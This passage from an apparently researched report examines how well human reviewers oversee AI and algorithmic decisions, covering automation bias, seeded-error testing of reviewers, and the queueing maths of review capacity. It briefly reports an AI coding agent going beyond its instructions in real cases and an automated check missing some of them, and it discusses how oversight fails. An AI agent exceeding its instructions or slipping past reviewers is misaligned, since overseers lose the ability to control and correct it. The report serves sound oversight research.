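These numbers don't apply directly to a benefits office. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the result to promote the automated check. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that customers use. In an earlier post, it reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it warned against replacing careful human review with the check for such changes. The experiment is good evidence about people who have got used to clicking "approve",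 as most users probably have, but it doesn't show the best that a trained reviewer can do.

The main recent European experiment tested whether reviewers would notice discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran it with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. If the professionals had been able to filter out discriminatory advice, they should have followed the system designed to reduce bias more often. According to TechDispatch's summary, they showed no tendency to do so. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

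This failure differs from rubber-stamping because even a careful reviewer may be unable to see the bias in a single file, as with DWP's older claimants. Giving reviewers more time for each file would help with careless approval but would do much less about this kind of bias.

TechDispatch describes two older medical experiments. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Neither study used a language model, so they are stronger evidence that bad advice can mislead experts than of how doctors respond to current AI systems.

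The result with explanations doesn't fit the common expectation that written reasons make reviewers more critical. Results from other experiments are mixed. TechDispatch cites one from 2023 that suggests good explanations can reduce automation bias, and one from 2021 in which explanations increased people's reliance on the system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws on a Stanford analysis to suggest that explanations help only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. The second condition may be less dependable, since payment had no consistent effect in *Bias in the Loop*.

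The first condition seems right, and it would account for the antidepressant study. Suppose a system refuses a loan because the applicant's salary payments stopped in March. A reviewer can check the bank statement. If the explanation is instead that the applicant's "overall profile" resembles those of past defaulters, it is just as easy to read but gives the reviewer nothing to check, so it can only make the output more persuasive.

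Reliance may also build up over time. Spatola found an association between AI systems that give direct answers and growing reliance on them. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, an organisation that tests its reviewers only in their first week will overestimate how well they catch errors.

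### Reviewers who disagree with the machine

Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a tool that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) acknowledges a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that staff could compare the score with a report about the family. The Claude Code testers had less information, but the command in front of them was plainly dangerous, so lack of information can't fully explain their result.

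American judges regularly disagree with algorithms, and Green argues that they mostly do so for the worse. Several studies found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Reviewers who don't simply approve recommendations can therefore still make outcomes less fair, and an organisation that only urges its staff to override more often may get more of the wrong overrides.

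### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used evidence of this kind to attack a whole approach to regulation. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. (The ICO's 2026 draft goes into more detail.) His argument can be set out as follows:

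1. Governments treat a risky algorithm as acceptable on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. This condition protects the public only if the overseers can reliably recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most research suggests that they can't.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place. It also makes the algorithm look safe and shifts the blame for errors from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.
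5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe.

Most of Green's article argues that people can't do the job of oversight. A rule against solely automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add a token human reviewer. Officials with real discretion tend to follow the system's bad advice or depart from its good advice. Rules on meaningful involvement add requirements that don't reliably help. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Green also relies on Bainbridge's point that an agency usually adopts a system because it outperforms the people who must then check it.

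The claim about blame rests on cases such as one in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man based on a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they weren't the ones who had chosen such an unreliable system for the department.

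Green's further argument, that oversight policies contradict themselves, is less convincing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that there is no reason to use scores that can't change sentences, since they can improve sentencing only by changing some. But a score can change the sentence in some cases without being the sole basis for any, and a court can find that it made no difference in Loomis's. The studies in the article suggest a harder problem, which is that judges often can't tell how much a score has influenced them.

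Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than leaving algorithms to run without people. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it. It would first consider whether society should ban the use outright, as Green believes it should ban police facial recognition. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the algorithm can do most or all of the work if the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people should remain in charge, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

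If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to test how they perform together. It would test laypeople in a laboratory first, then the professionals who will use the system, and keep monitoring after the launch. Finally, it would publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or a democratic body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the city council has discussed their reports in public and approved the request.

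### Replies to Green

One reply is that most of the notorious failures happened under bad conditions, so they don't prove that people are incapable of oversight. According to TechDispatch, which draws on Sterz and colleagues (2024), a reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Each of the field cases lacked at least one of these. Cigna's doctors signed without opening the files, some Polish managers forbade overrides, and Robodebt's targets gave staff a reason to want the notices sent. We can't tell from these cases how the same people would have done with a manageable caseload and a supportive manager.

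This is a fair objection to the claim that people can never oversee algorithms, but it doesn't justify the policies. The four conditions are necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous command and refuse it with one action, yet 86% approved it. The conditions also cost money. On Cigna's own projections, proper review would have removed the reason for refusing the claims. If organisations seldom provide good conditions unless forced to, a law that only requires a human reviewer will mostly produce bad oversight.

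Another objection to Green is that reliable protection is too high a standard. A reviewer who catches one error in seven still spares some people harm, as long as she introduces fewer errors than she catches. Whether she reduces errors overall depends on what the agency would have done without her. Suppose it would never let an algorithm with a 2% error rate act alone and would have waited for one with a 1% error rate, but adopts the worse algorithm because it has reviewers. If they catch errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers and add none, about 1.7% of decisions will still be wrong, compared with 1% if the agency had waited and used no reviewers. The reviewers are a benefit if the agency would have used the same algorithm without them.

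Some of the same criticisms apply to the proposed alternative. A city council's approval can make a flawed system look safe, just as a reviewer's signature can, and councillors are unlikely to know more about the algorithm than the officials who use it. Laboratory tests may overstate how well reviewers perform, because volunteers in a short study haven't had months to grow used to the system. The plan to keep monitoring the system addresses this last problem, provided the agency is willing to withdraw it if the results are poor.

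In practice the two sides recommend much the same things. TechDispatch calls for regular outside audits of how far staff depend on the system. It says auditors should consider whether reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, a technique Green also finds promising. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, TechDispatch says the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and apply safeguards accordingly. The two sides still disagree about what an agency may do when it has no evidence that its reviewers can catch errors. TechDispatch recommends improving the reviewers' working conditions, training and tools, while Green would not let the agency use the algorithm until it had that evidence.

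## How to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement

If an AI system never makes a mistake, a reviewer who reads every file closely and one who clicks "approve" without looking will both approve everything. Their approval rates therefore can't show which of them would notice if the system began to fail.

The same problem affects real figures, such as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. How often a good reviewer should object depends on how often the system is wrong:

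override rate = (AI error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of outputs that are correct × share of those wrongly overridden)

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a careful and a careless reviewer each handle 1,000 cases, on different systems. Each wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 1% | 5% |
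| Wrong outputs | 10 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 9 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | about 10 | about 10 |
| Total overrides | about 19 | about 20 |
| Errors approved | 1 | 40 |

A manager who sees only the totals would think the two equally strict, although one let through a single wrong decision and the other 40. A fixed band of "healthy" override rates can't separate them, and a reviewer who falls below the band can easily get back into it by overriding a few outputs at random.

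The override rate is more useful if the organisation also knows how often the system is wrong. The careless reviewer made 20 overrides when there were 50 errors, so he missed at least 60% of the errors even if every override was right. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That holds only over enough cases, because if the system errs in 1% of cases, there is a 60% chance that 50 in a row contain no error. The organisation must also get the error rate from someone other than the reviewers it is judging.

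### Planting errors with known answers

With seeded cases, the organisation doesn't need to know the system's error rate. If it plants 50 wrong outputs, the careful reviewer will catch about 45 and the careless one about 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their true catch rates are about 79% to 96% and 11% to 33%, so the test easily separates them. Fifty cases are too few to reliably separate a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80%, because 40 catches give an interval of 67% to 89%, which overlaps the interval for 45.

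Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a test. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the test images.

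Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the covert item. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than on the projected images, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real threats. An earlier study they cite found a link between the two kinds of test in one set of data but not in another.

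The same data show how many tests it takes to compare individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for rough comparisons. If a low score has consequences for the person, the recommended minimum is 0.8, which took 159 images. By the formula, 50 images would have given only about 0.56. So although fifty seeded cases are enough to expose a reviewer who catches one error in five, they are a poor basis for ranking colleagues.

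By the last half-year, it took 324 images to reach a reliability of 0.8. Scores had risen until most screeners were near the top, so their scores differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

### Tests that reviewers recognise

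Secrecy matters because people may behave differently when they know that a case is a test, as *Blind testing in firearms* points out, so announced tests may overstate their accuracy. But people can still identify a hidden test if it looks unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport, and about a third of the images looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

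A forensic laboratory in Houston tests its analysts with invented evidence, which its quality staff submit under invented names through the police property room so that it looks like real casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51. They recognised some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and explains how, and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. The explanations help the laboratory improve the disguise, but the reward also gives analysts a reason to look for tests.

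All 901 results were satisfactory. A perfect score could mean that the analysts are excellent or that the tests were too easy. The few unexpected findings came from errors in preparing the samples. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated it. An organisation that disciplines reviewers over seeded cases should therefore first check that the expected answers are correct.

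Making hard tests also takes skill. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, but the first errors were too basic to be useful. Better ones came partly from deleting text that a careful reader would notice was missing. A lender could similarly remove one month's bank statement from a file and leave in place an AI output that treats the income as proven.

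The AI system's own past errors may be the best ones to plant when testing reviewers. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's real errors by the miss rate on independently invented errors planted as a test. If a reviewer misses 40% of the real errors but only 10% of the invented ones, the ratio is four, and the test greatly overstates how well the reviewer catches real errors. This could easily happen, because invented errors may be crude, while the system's errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for people too. Reusing real errors with new names and dates reduces the problem, as long as the organisation keeps the set of test errors secret and changes it regularly.

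### What seeding costs and whom it could harm

The Houston laboratory aims to make tests about 5% of its monthly casework, and estimates that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. It was still submitting test cases at the end of 2025, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). In the earlier example of ten reviewers who need fifteen minutes per case, giving each reviewer 50 seeded cases would take 125 hours of review time in total. If seeded cases made up 5% of the caseload, each reviewer would need about six weeks to review all 50. Real applicants would wait a little longer because each test takes a place in the queue.

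Test cases must never affect a decision about a real person. If a manager attaches a false fraud flag to a live benefit claim and the reviewer misses the error, an honest claimant loses money. It is safer to use invented people or closed cases, and to block the result before it reaches the payment system. The organisation should also keep test cases out of the labels it uses to retrain the model.

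A hospital study shows that test cases can be hidden in reviewers' normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They gave the images invented names and dates of birth and kept the readings out of the official records. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a test. The same cancers were easier to find in a laboratory session where half the images showed cancer, so a test with a high share of errors can overstate performance. Each radiologist read only about seven of the planted cases, which is too few to assess any one doctor, but the combined results can be used to assess the department.

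Safeguards can fail, though. According to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two test DNA profiles to CODIS, the database system American police search for matches. A less obvious danger is that an airport bag with a false gun in it may also contain a real one. At the airport in the Buser study, screeners who found a projected threat had to examine the bag again without it.

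### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, so a reviewer pool also needs seeded cases with correct outputs to measure false alarms. The airport study had no usable count of false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids.

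Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates two qualities, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, defines plainly. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell a flawed output from a sound one. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before objecting. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs that someone rejects, *F* the share of correct outputs that he rejects, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then:

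sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The careful reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of 3.6 and a threshold of 0.5. The careless one has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.6, so he is worse at seeing errors and less willing to object. If his manager tells him to object more often and his sensitivity stays the same, he can match his colleague's 90% catch rate only by overriding about 42% of the correct outputs, or roughly 400 of his 1,000 cases. Telling him to be stricter lowers his threshold, but raising his sensitivity requires something like better evidence or training.

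An accuracy score does not separate rubber-stamping from justified agreement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people require. False alarms, where a reviewer overrides a correct output, are also hard to measure when they are rare. If a reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, there is a 40% chance of seeing at least one false alarm in 50 correct seeded cases. An organisation would probably have to combine the results of many reviewers.

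### What the other measures can show

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, since software can record it automatically. A very short time can rule out a proper check, as 1.2 seconds did at Cigna, but a long time proves little because reviewers can leave the file open while they do something else. A fall in review time is also hard to interpret. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display of an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

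A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, because a reviewer can't check a salary against a bank statement he never opened. But he can open a document without reading it, and if he knows about the log, he can click through every page. It also matters how much of the evidence he opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that contained planted errors and could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, who may read a page and still miss the error, but it suggests why a log that shows only that the reviewer opened "the file" is too coarse.

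In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the first decision. This works on real cases and can find errors that nobody thought to plant. In Houston, 8 of 40 blind checks of firearms evidence led to a consultation because the two examiners reached different conclusions. In ordinary checks there, the second examiner can see the first one's notes, which makes it easier to simply agree.

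Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, points out that five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree consistently and still be wrong. Two rubber-stampers will also agree every time. Even careful reviewers tend to miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone, an explanation Ghanem takes from older research on software faults. Suppose 80% of errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer then misses 20% of errors overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same error only 4% of the time, but in this example both miss it about 13% of the time. Most organisations would have enough reviewer time to double-check only a random sample of cases. Reviewers can defeat this check by comparing notes,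 or by always choosing the answer they expect a colleague to choose.

Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI output shows how often the output changes their minds. Tallam describes a controlled study in which AI suggestions made people more confident and drew their answers towards the AI's, but didn't make them faster. An organisation can use the first judgements to find cases where a reviewer dropped a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Some changes of mind are justified, since the AI may have noticed something real. The measure also depends on an honest first attempt. If 95% of cases end in approval, a reviewer can enter "approve" every time without reading and still look independent and accurate.

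Successful appeals come from outside the pool, so reviewers can't improve this measure simply by agreeing with one another. But appeals give a very incomplete count of errors. If 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and one in twenty of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the record shows ten reversals, an apparent error rate of 1% instead of 20%. An organisation can lower the figure further by making appeals slower or harder to find. A rise in one reviewer's reversals is a good reason to check their other cases, but a low number is no evidence that they read the cases.

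### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Some regulators already recommend planted errors, but no standard test exists for whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with the EU AI Act. In a checklist audit, an auditor would confirm, for example, that reviewers have been told about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether reviewers noticed faulty outputs and overrode them correctly during a set period of work.

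A pool of rubber-stampers could pass the checklist. The empirical test is much harder to pass by accident, but it needs people who can design experiments, and a result from hiring may not apply to medicine. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a new model version or a change of staff could make the old result useless. A later version of the article, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, still lists the timing of new tests among the difficulties.

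The 2025 article suggests combining a checklist with an empirical test, to be used when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. Operating data would be a better trigger for the test, such as review times too short for anyone to have read the file, or an override rate well below the system's known error rate.

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer to test a reviewer against. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of hiring, where the company that built the system and the company that uses it may define fairness differently. Without a known correct outcome, it is hard to prove that the system swayed the reviewer. They think expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Seeded cases work best with errors that nobody disputes, such as a misread salary, so they don't solve this problem.

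Where the right answer is clear, somebody still has to set a pass mark. If the mark is catching 80% of errors, a test of 50 seeded cases cannot quite confirm that even the careful reviewer meets it, because 45 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 79%. Testing ten such reviewers together, with 500 seeded cases in total, would narrow the range to about 87% to 92%. But an average can hide a bad reviewer. If nine reviewers catch 90% of errors and the tenth catches 20%, the pool catches 83% and passes, while people whose cases go to the tenth reviewer get little protection.

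## Utilisation and the waiting time of cases

Even a pool of careful reviewers can fail people by reaching their cases too late. How long cases wait depends largely on utilisation, which for a pool of *c* reviewers is

ρ = λτ / *c*

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and τ is the review time in hours. Suppose ten reviewers handle simpler cases than in the earlier example, so each case takes six minutes instead of fifteen. Their capacity is 100 cases an hour, so if 80 arrive each hour, utilisation is 80 × 0.1 / 10, or 80%. As in the capacity calculation, τ should be the time a proper check takes, not the recorded average, which falls when reviewers hurry.

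### Why cases wait when reviewers have time to spare

At 80% utilisation, two of the ten reviewers are free on average, yet some cases still wait because cases arrive unevenly. In a quiet ten minutes, reviewers run out of work, and they can't save that time for the next rush. After a rush, the pool clears the backlog with its spare capacity, which is 20 cases an hour at 80% utilisation but only five at 95%. The same backlog therefore takes four times as long to clear at 95%, and another rush is more likely to arrive before the pool has recovered.

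According to another post on the tianpan.co blog, *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die*, 200 cases a day need four reviewers "just to break even" if each completes 50. This is 100% utilisation, which leaves no spare capacity. If cases arrive at random, the four reviewers would slowly fall behind because they could never make up the time lost in quiet periods.

Little's law connects the number of cases in a queue with the time they spend there:

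*L* = λ*W*

*L* is the average number of cases waiting and *W* is their average wait. If 90 cases arrive per hour and wait four minutes on average, six cases are waiting on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that each case accumulates waiting time while it is in the queue. Six cases waiting throughout an hour accumulate 360 minutes, or four minutes for each of the 90 arrivals.

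The law holds whatever order reviewers take cases in, and even if arrivals rise and fall during the day. It also works for one class of cases in a mixed queue, so an organisation can work out the average wait for fraud flags by counting only those flags. But it only relates averages over a period that has ended. Predicting a wait requires a model of how cases arrive and how long reviews take.

### Ten reviewers at six minutes per case

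Call centres commonly use the Erlang C formula to decide how many agents to schedule. Let *a* = λτ, the number of reviewers that the arriving work would keep busy. The probability that a new case has to wait is

*C* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = *a*^*c* / (*c*! (1 − ρ))

and the mean wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is

mean wait = *C* × τ / (*c*(1 − ρ))

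For the ten reviewers, this gives:

| Utilisation | Cases per hour | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Slowest 5% wait more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 90 | 67% | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 95 | 83% | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 96% | 58 minutes | 3 hours |

Between 80% and 95%, the pool receives 19% more cases, but the mean wait is eight times as long. The steep rise comes mostly from dividing by 1 − ρ, the spare share of capacity. (The figures for 99% are long-run averages, which a pool would take weeks to reach.)

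The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. In this example, one review in ten would take more than about 14 minutes. The formula also assumes that any reviewer can take any case and that no case leaves the queue before review.

*Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, shows data from a small call centre over 3,867 hours. The results for individual hours are widely scattered, but average waits rise with utilisation much as the formula predicts. The formula can still be badly wrong for busy call centres because it ignores callers who hang up and so shorten the queue for everyone else. It may suit case files better, since a benefit claim stays in the queue however long it waits.

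The assumption about arrivals is less likely to hold. Suppose an AI system scores applications overnight and delivers 700 flagged cases at the start of an eight-hour day. Utilisation for the day is 87.5%, and Erlang C gives a mean wait of about three minutes at that level. But the ten reviewers need seven hours to clear the batch, so the average case waits three and a half hours. Releasing the cases gradually would make the queue look shorter without shortening the applicants' wait.

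### A day at 110% of capacity

If 110 cases arrive per hour for eight hours, the pool receives 880 and completes 800, which leaves 80 waiting at the end of the day. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on limiting how much AI-generated material reaches reviewers, describes how such a backlog develops. If *Q* is the review time that the backlog needs, *A* the review time that new cases need, and *K* the review time the pool can provide in a day, then

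tomorrow's *Q* = today's *Q* + *A* − *K*, or zero if that is negative

The 80 cases would take one reviewer eight hours, or the whole pool 48 minutes. If arrivals fall to 90 an hour the next day, the backlog shrinks by only ten cases an hour and takes the whole day to clear. At 95 an hour, it takes two days. If arrivals stay at 110, the backlog grows by 80 cases each day and reaches 400 after five days. Naito proves that the backlog has no upper limit if arriving work exceeds capacity on average.

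The blog post describes a queue 10% over capacity as having an infinite expected wait, which is true only if the overload never ends. If the overload lasts one day, the last case to arrive waits 48 minutes of working time, though people whose cases arrive late in the day also wait overnight.

Sending fewer cases to reviewers would prevent the overload, but this is not always safe. In the *Operating Imperfect AI* model, managers can change the risk threshold above which a case goes to a reviewer. When the AI system is unreliable enough and cases arrive fast enough, no threshold can both maintain the safety standard and stop the queue from growing without limit.

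### Uneven review times

Two pools with the same utilisation can have very different queues. For a single reviewer with random arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × τ

where *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. If every review takes exactly the same time, *v* is 0, and for the exponential distribution it is 1.

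Suppose a reviewer is at 90% utilisation and her cases take six minutes on average. The mean wait is 27 minutes if every case takes exactly six minutes, and 54 minutes if review times are exponentially distributed. If nine in ten cases take three minutes and the rest take 33, the average is still six minutes, but *v* is 2.25 and the mean wait is 88 minutes. Long cases then take up 55% of the reviewer's working time, so a new case that finds her busy is more likely than not to arrive during a long one.

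For a pool of several reviewers, Gans and colleagues approximate the wait by multiplying the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + *v*)/2. With this mixture of short and long cases, the mean wait for the ten reviewers at 90% utilisation would be about 6.5 minutes instead of four.

AI can make review times more uneven even if it saves work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare a team that does each task by hand in about an hour with one that spends half an hour checking an AI draft. In 15% of cases the check misses an error, which later comes back to the same team and takes more than two hours to repair on average. Including repairs, the AI route takes an average of 51 minutes per task, but *v* rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 for AI-assisted work. Waits are shorter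 with AI only when the manual team would be more than about 76% utilised, because the time saved then matters more than the unevenness. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 76% threshold will differ in a real office.

Timing only the first check understates utilisation. In the example, if the AI-assisted team records half an hour per task and leaves out the repairs, its dashboard will show 55% when the true figure is about 94%.

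### What counts as available time

The *c* in the utilisation formula is the number of people reviewing cases at a given time, which is smaller than the number on the payroll. Gans and colleagues describe how call centres calculate the staff they need on the phones, then add more to cover breaks, meetings, training and absence. In one of their sample schedules, agents take calls for seven hours of a nine-hour day.

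Suppose an organisation employs ten reviewers for eight hours a day:

| | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|
| Paid hours | 80 |
| After an hour each for breaks and meetings | 70 |
| After one reviewer in ten is absent or in training | 63 |
| After 5 hours of appeals | 58 |
| After 4 hours of second reviews | 54 |

If 480 cases arrive in a day and need six minutes each, they require 48 hours of work. Utilisation is 60% when measured against paid hours, but 89% when measured against the time available for first reviews. Instead of subtracting the time for appeals and second reviews from the available hours, an organisation could add it to the arriving work, and should do so if the number of appeals and second reviews rises with the number of cases. With either method, it must count this time exactly once.

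### From a deadline to a capacity threshold

How long a case can safely wait depends on what happens to the person affected in the meantime. The blog post suggests that a decision on whether to publish something can wait for hours, while a customer whose account is frozen needs an answer within minutes.

In *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) compares the wait for human review with the time in which someone can still undo an action without growing costs. In one example, an agent that tries to place an order of €50,000 or more must wait for a human operator, and the system refuses the order if the operator doesn't rule within 600 seconds. Besanson calculates the mean wait with the Erlang C formula and considers human review ineffective if that wait exceeds the time limit.

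The mean wait is too lenient a test. At 95% utilisation, the ten-reviewer pool would just pass, with a mean wait of 9.9 minutes. But by the same formula, 36% of cases would wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer, and a reviewer who received a case at the last moment would have no time to read the file. Refusing late orders would shorten the queue somewhat, but nobody would have considered those orders before they were refused.

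A better approach is to choose the longest tolerable wait for the slowest 5% of cases. Under the Erlang C assumptions, the share of cases that wait longer than a time *T* is

*C* × e^(−*c*(1 − ρ)*T*/τ)

The organisation sets this equal to 0.05 and tries different values of ρ in a spreadsheet until the two sides match. For a pool of ten reviewers, with six-minute cases and a ten-minute limit on the wait before review starts, the capacity threshold is about 86%.

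The same deadline gives very different thresholds for other pool sizes:

| Reviewers | Highest utilisation if 95% of cases are to wait ten minutes or less |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 97% |

In a large pool, someone finishes a case every few seconds, so a new case seldom waits long even when nearly everyone is busy. Cases wait longer in a smaller pool at the same utilisation, so an organisation that splits a pool can't simply keep the old utilisation threshold for each part.

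The threshold also depends on how much review times vary. Under the approximation for uneven review times, the threshold for ten reviewers rises to about 92% if every case takes exactly six minutes and falls to about 80% with the mixture of three-minute and 33-minute cases.

These thresholds assume that no reviewer is absent. If one of ten reviewers is ill, a pool at 86% utilisation rises to 95%, and the slowest 5% of cases wait more than 38 minutes instead of ten. With a two-hour limit, the formula would allow ten reviewers to run at over 98%, but a single absence overloads a pool of ten that runs above 90%, so such a pool needs someone who can step in.

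A deadline only limits delay. Naito proposes finding a second limit by plotting each day's workload against errors discovered later, such as reversed decisions, and keeping the workload below the level at which errors start to rise. The organisation should use whichever limit is lower. For some queues, such as those with a deadline of several days, the limit based on errors may well be lower.

### Where a figure such as 80% comes from

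Call centres have no single standard for utilisation. Gans and colleagues describe a catalogue retailer that ran at about 65% utilisation in a busy hour, with 95 agents and an average wait of about one second. Twelve centres belonging to an American health insurer averaged 91% utilisation and a 31-second wait. Another large centre ran at about 80% at its daily peak. Gans and colleagues think this was because its specialised agents could not take ordinary calls, so the 80% was probably a side effect of how the centre divided its work.

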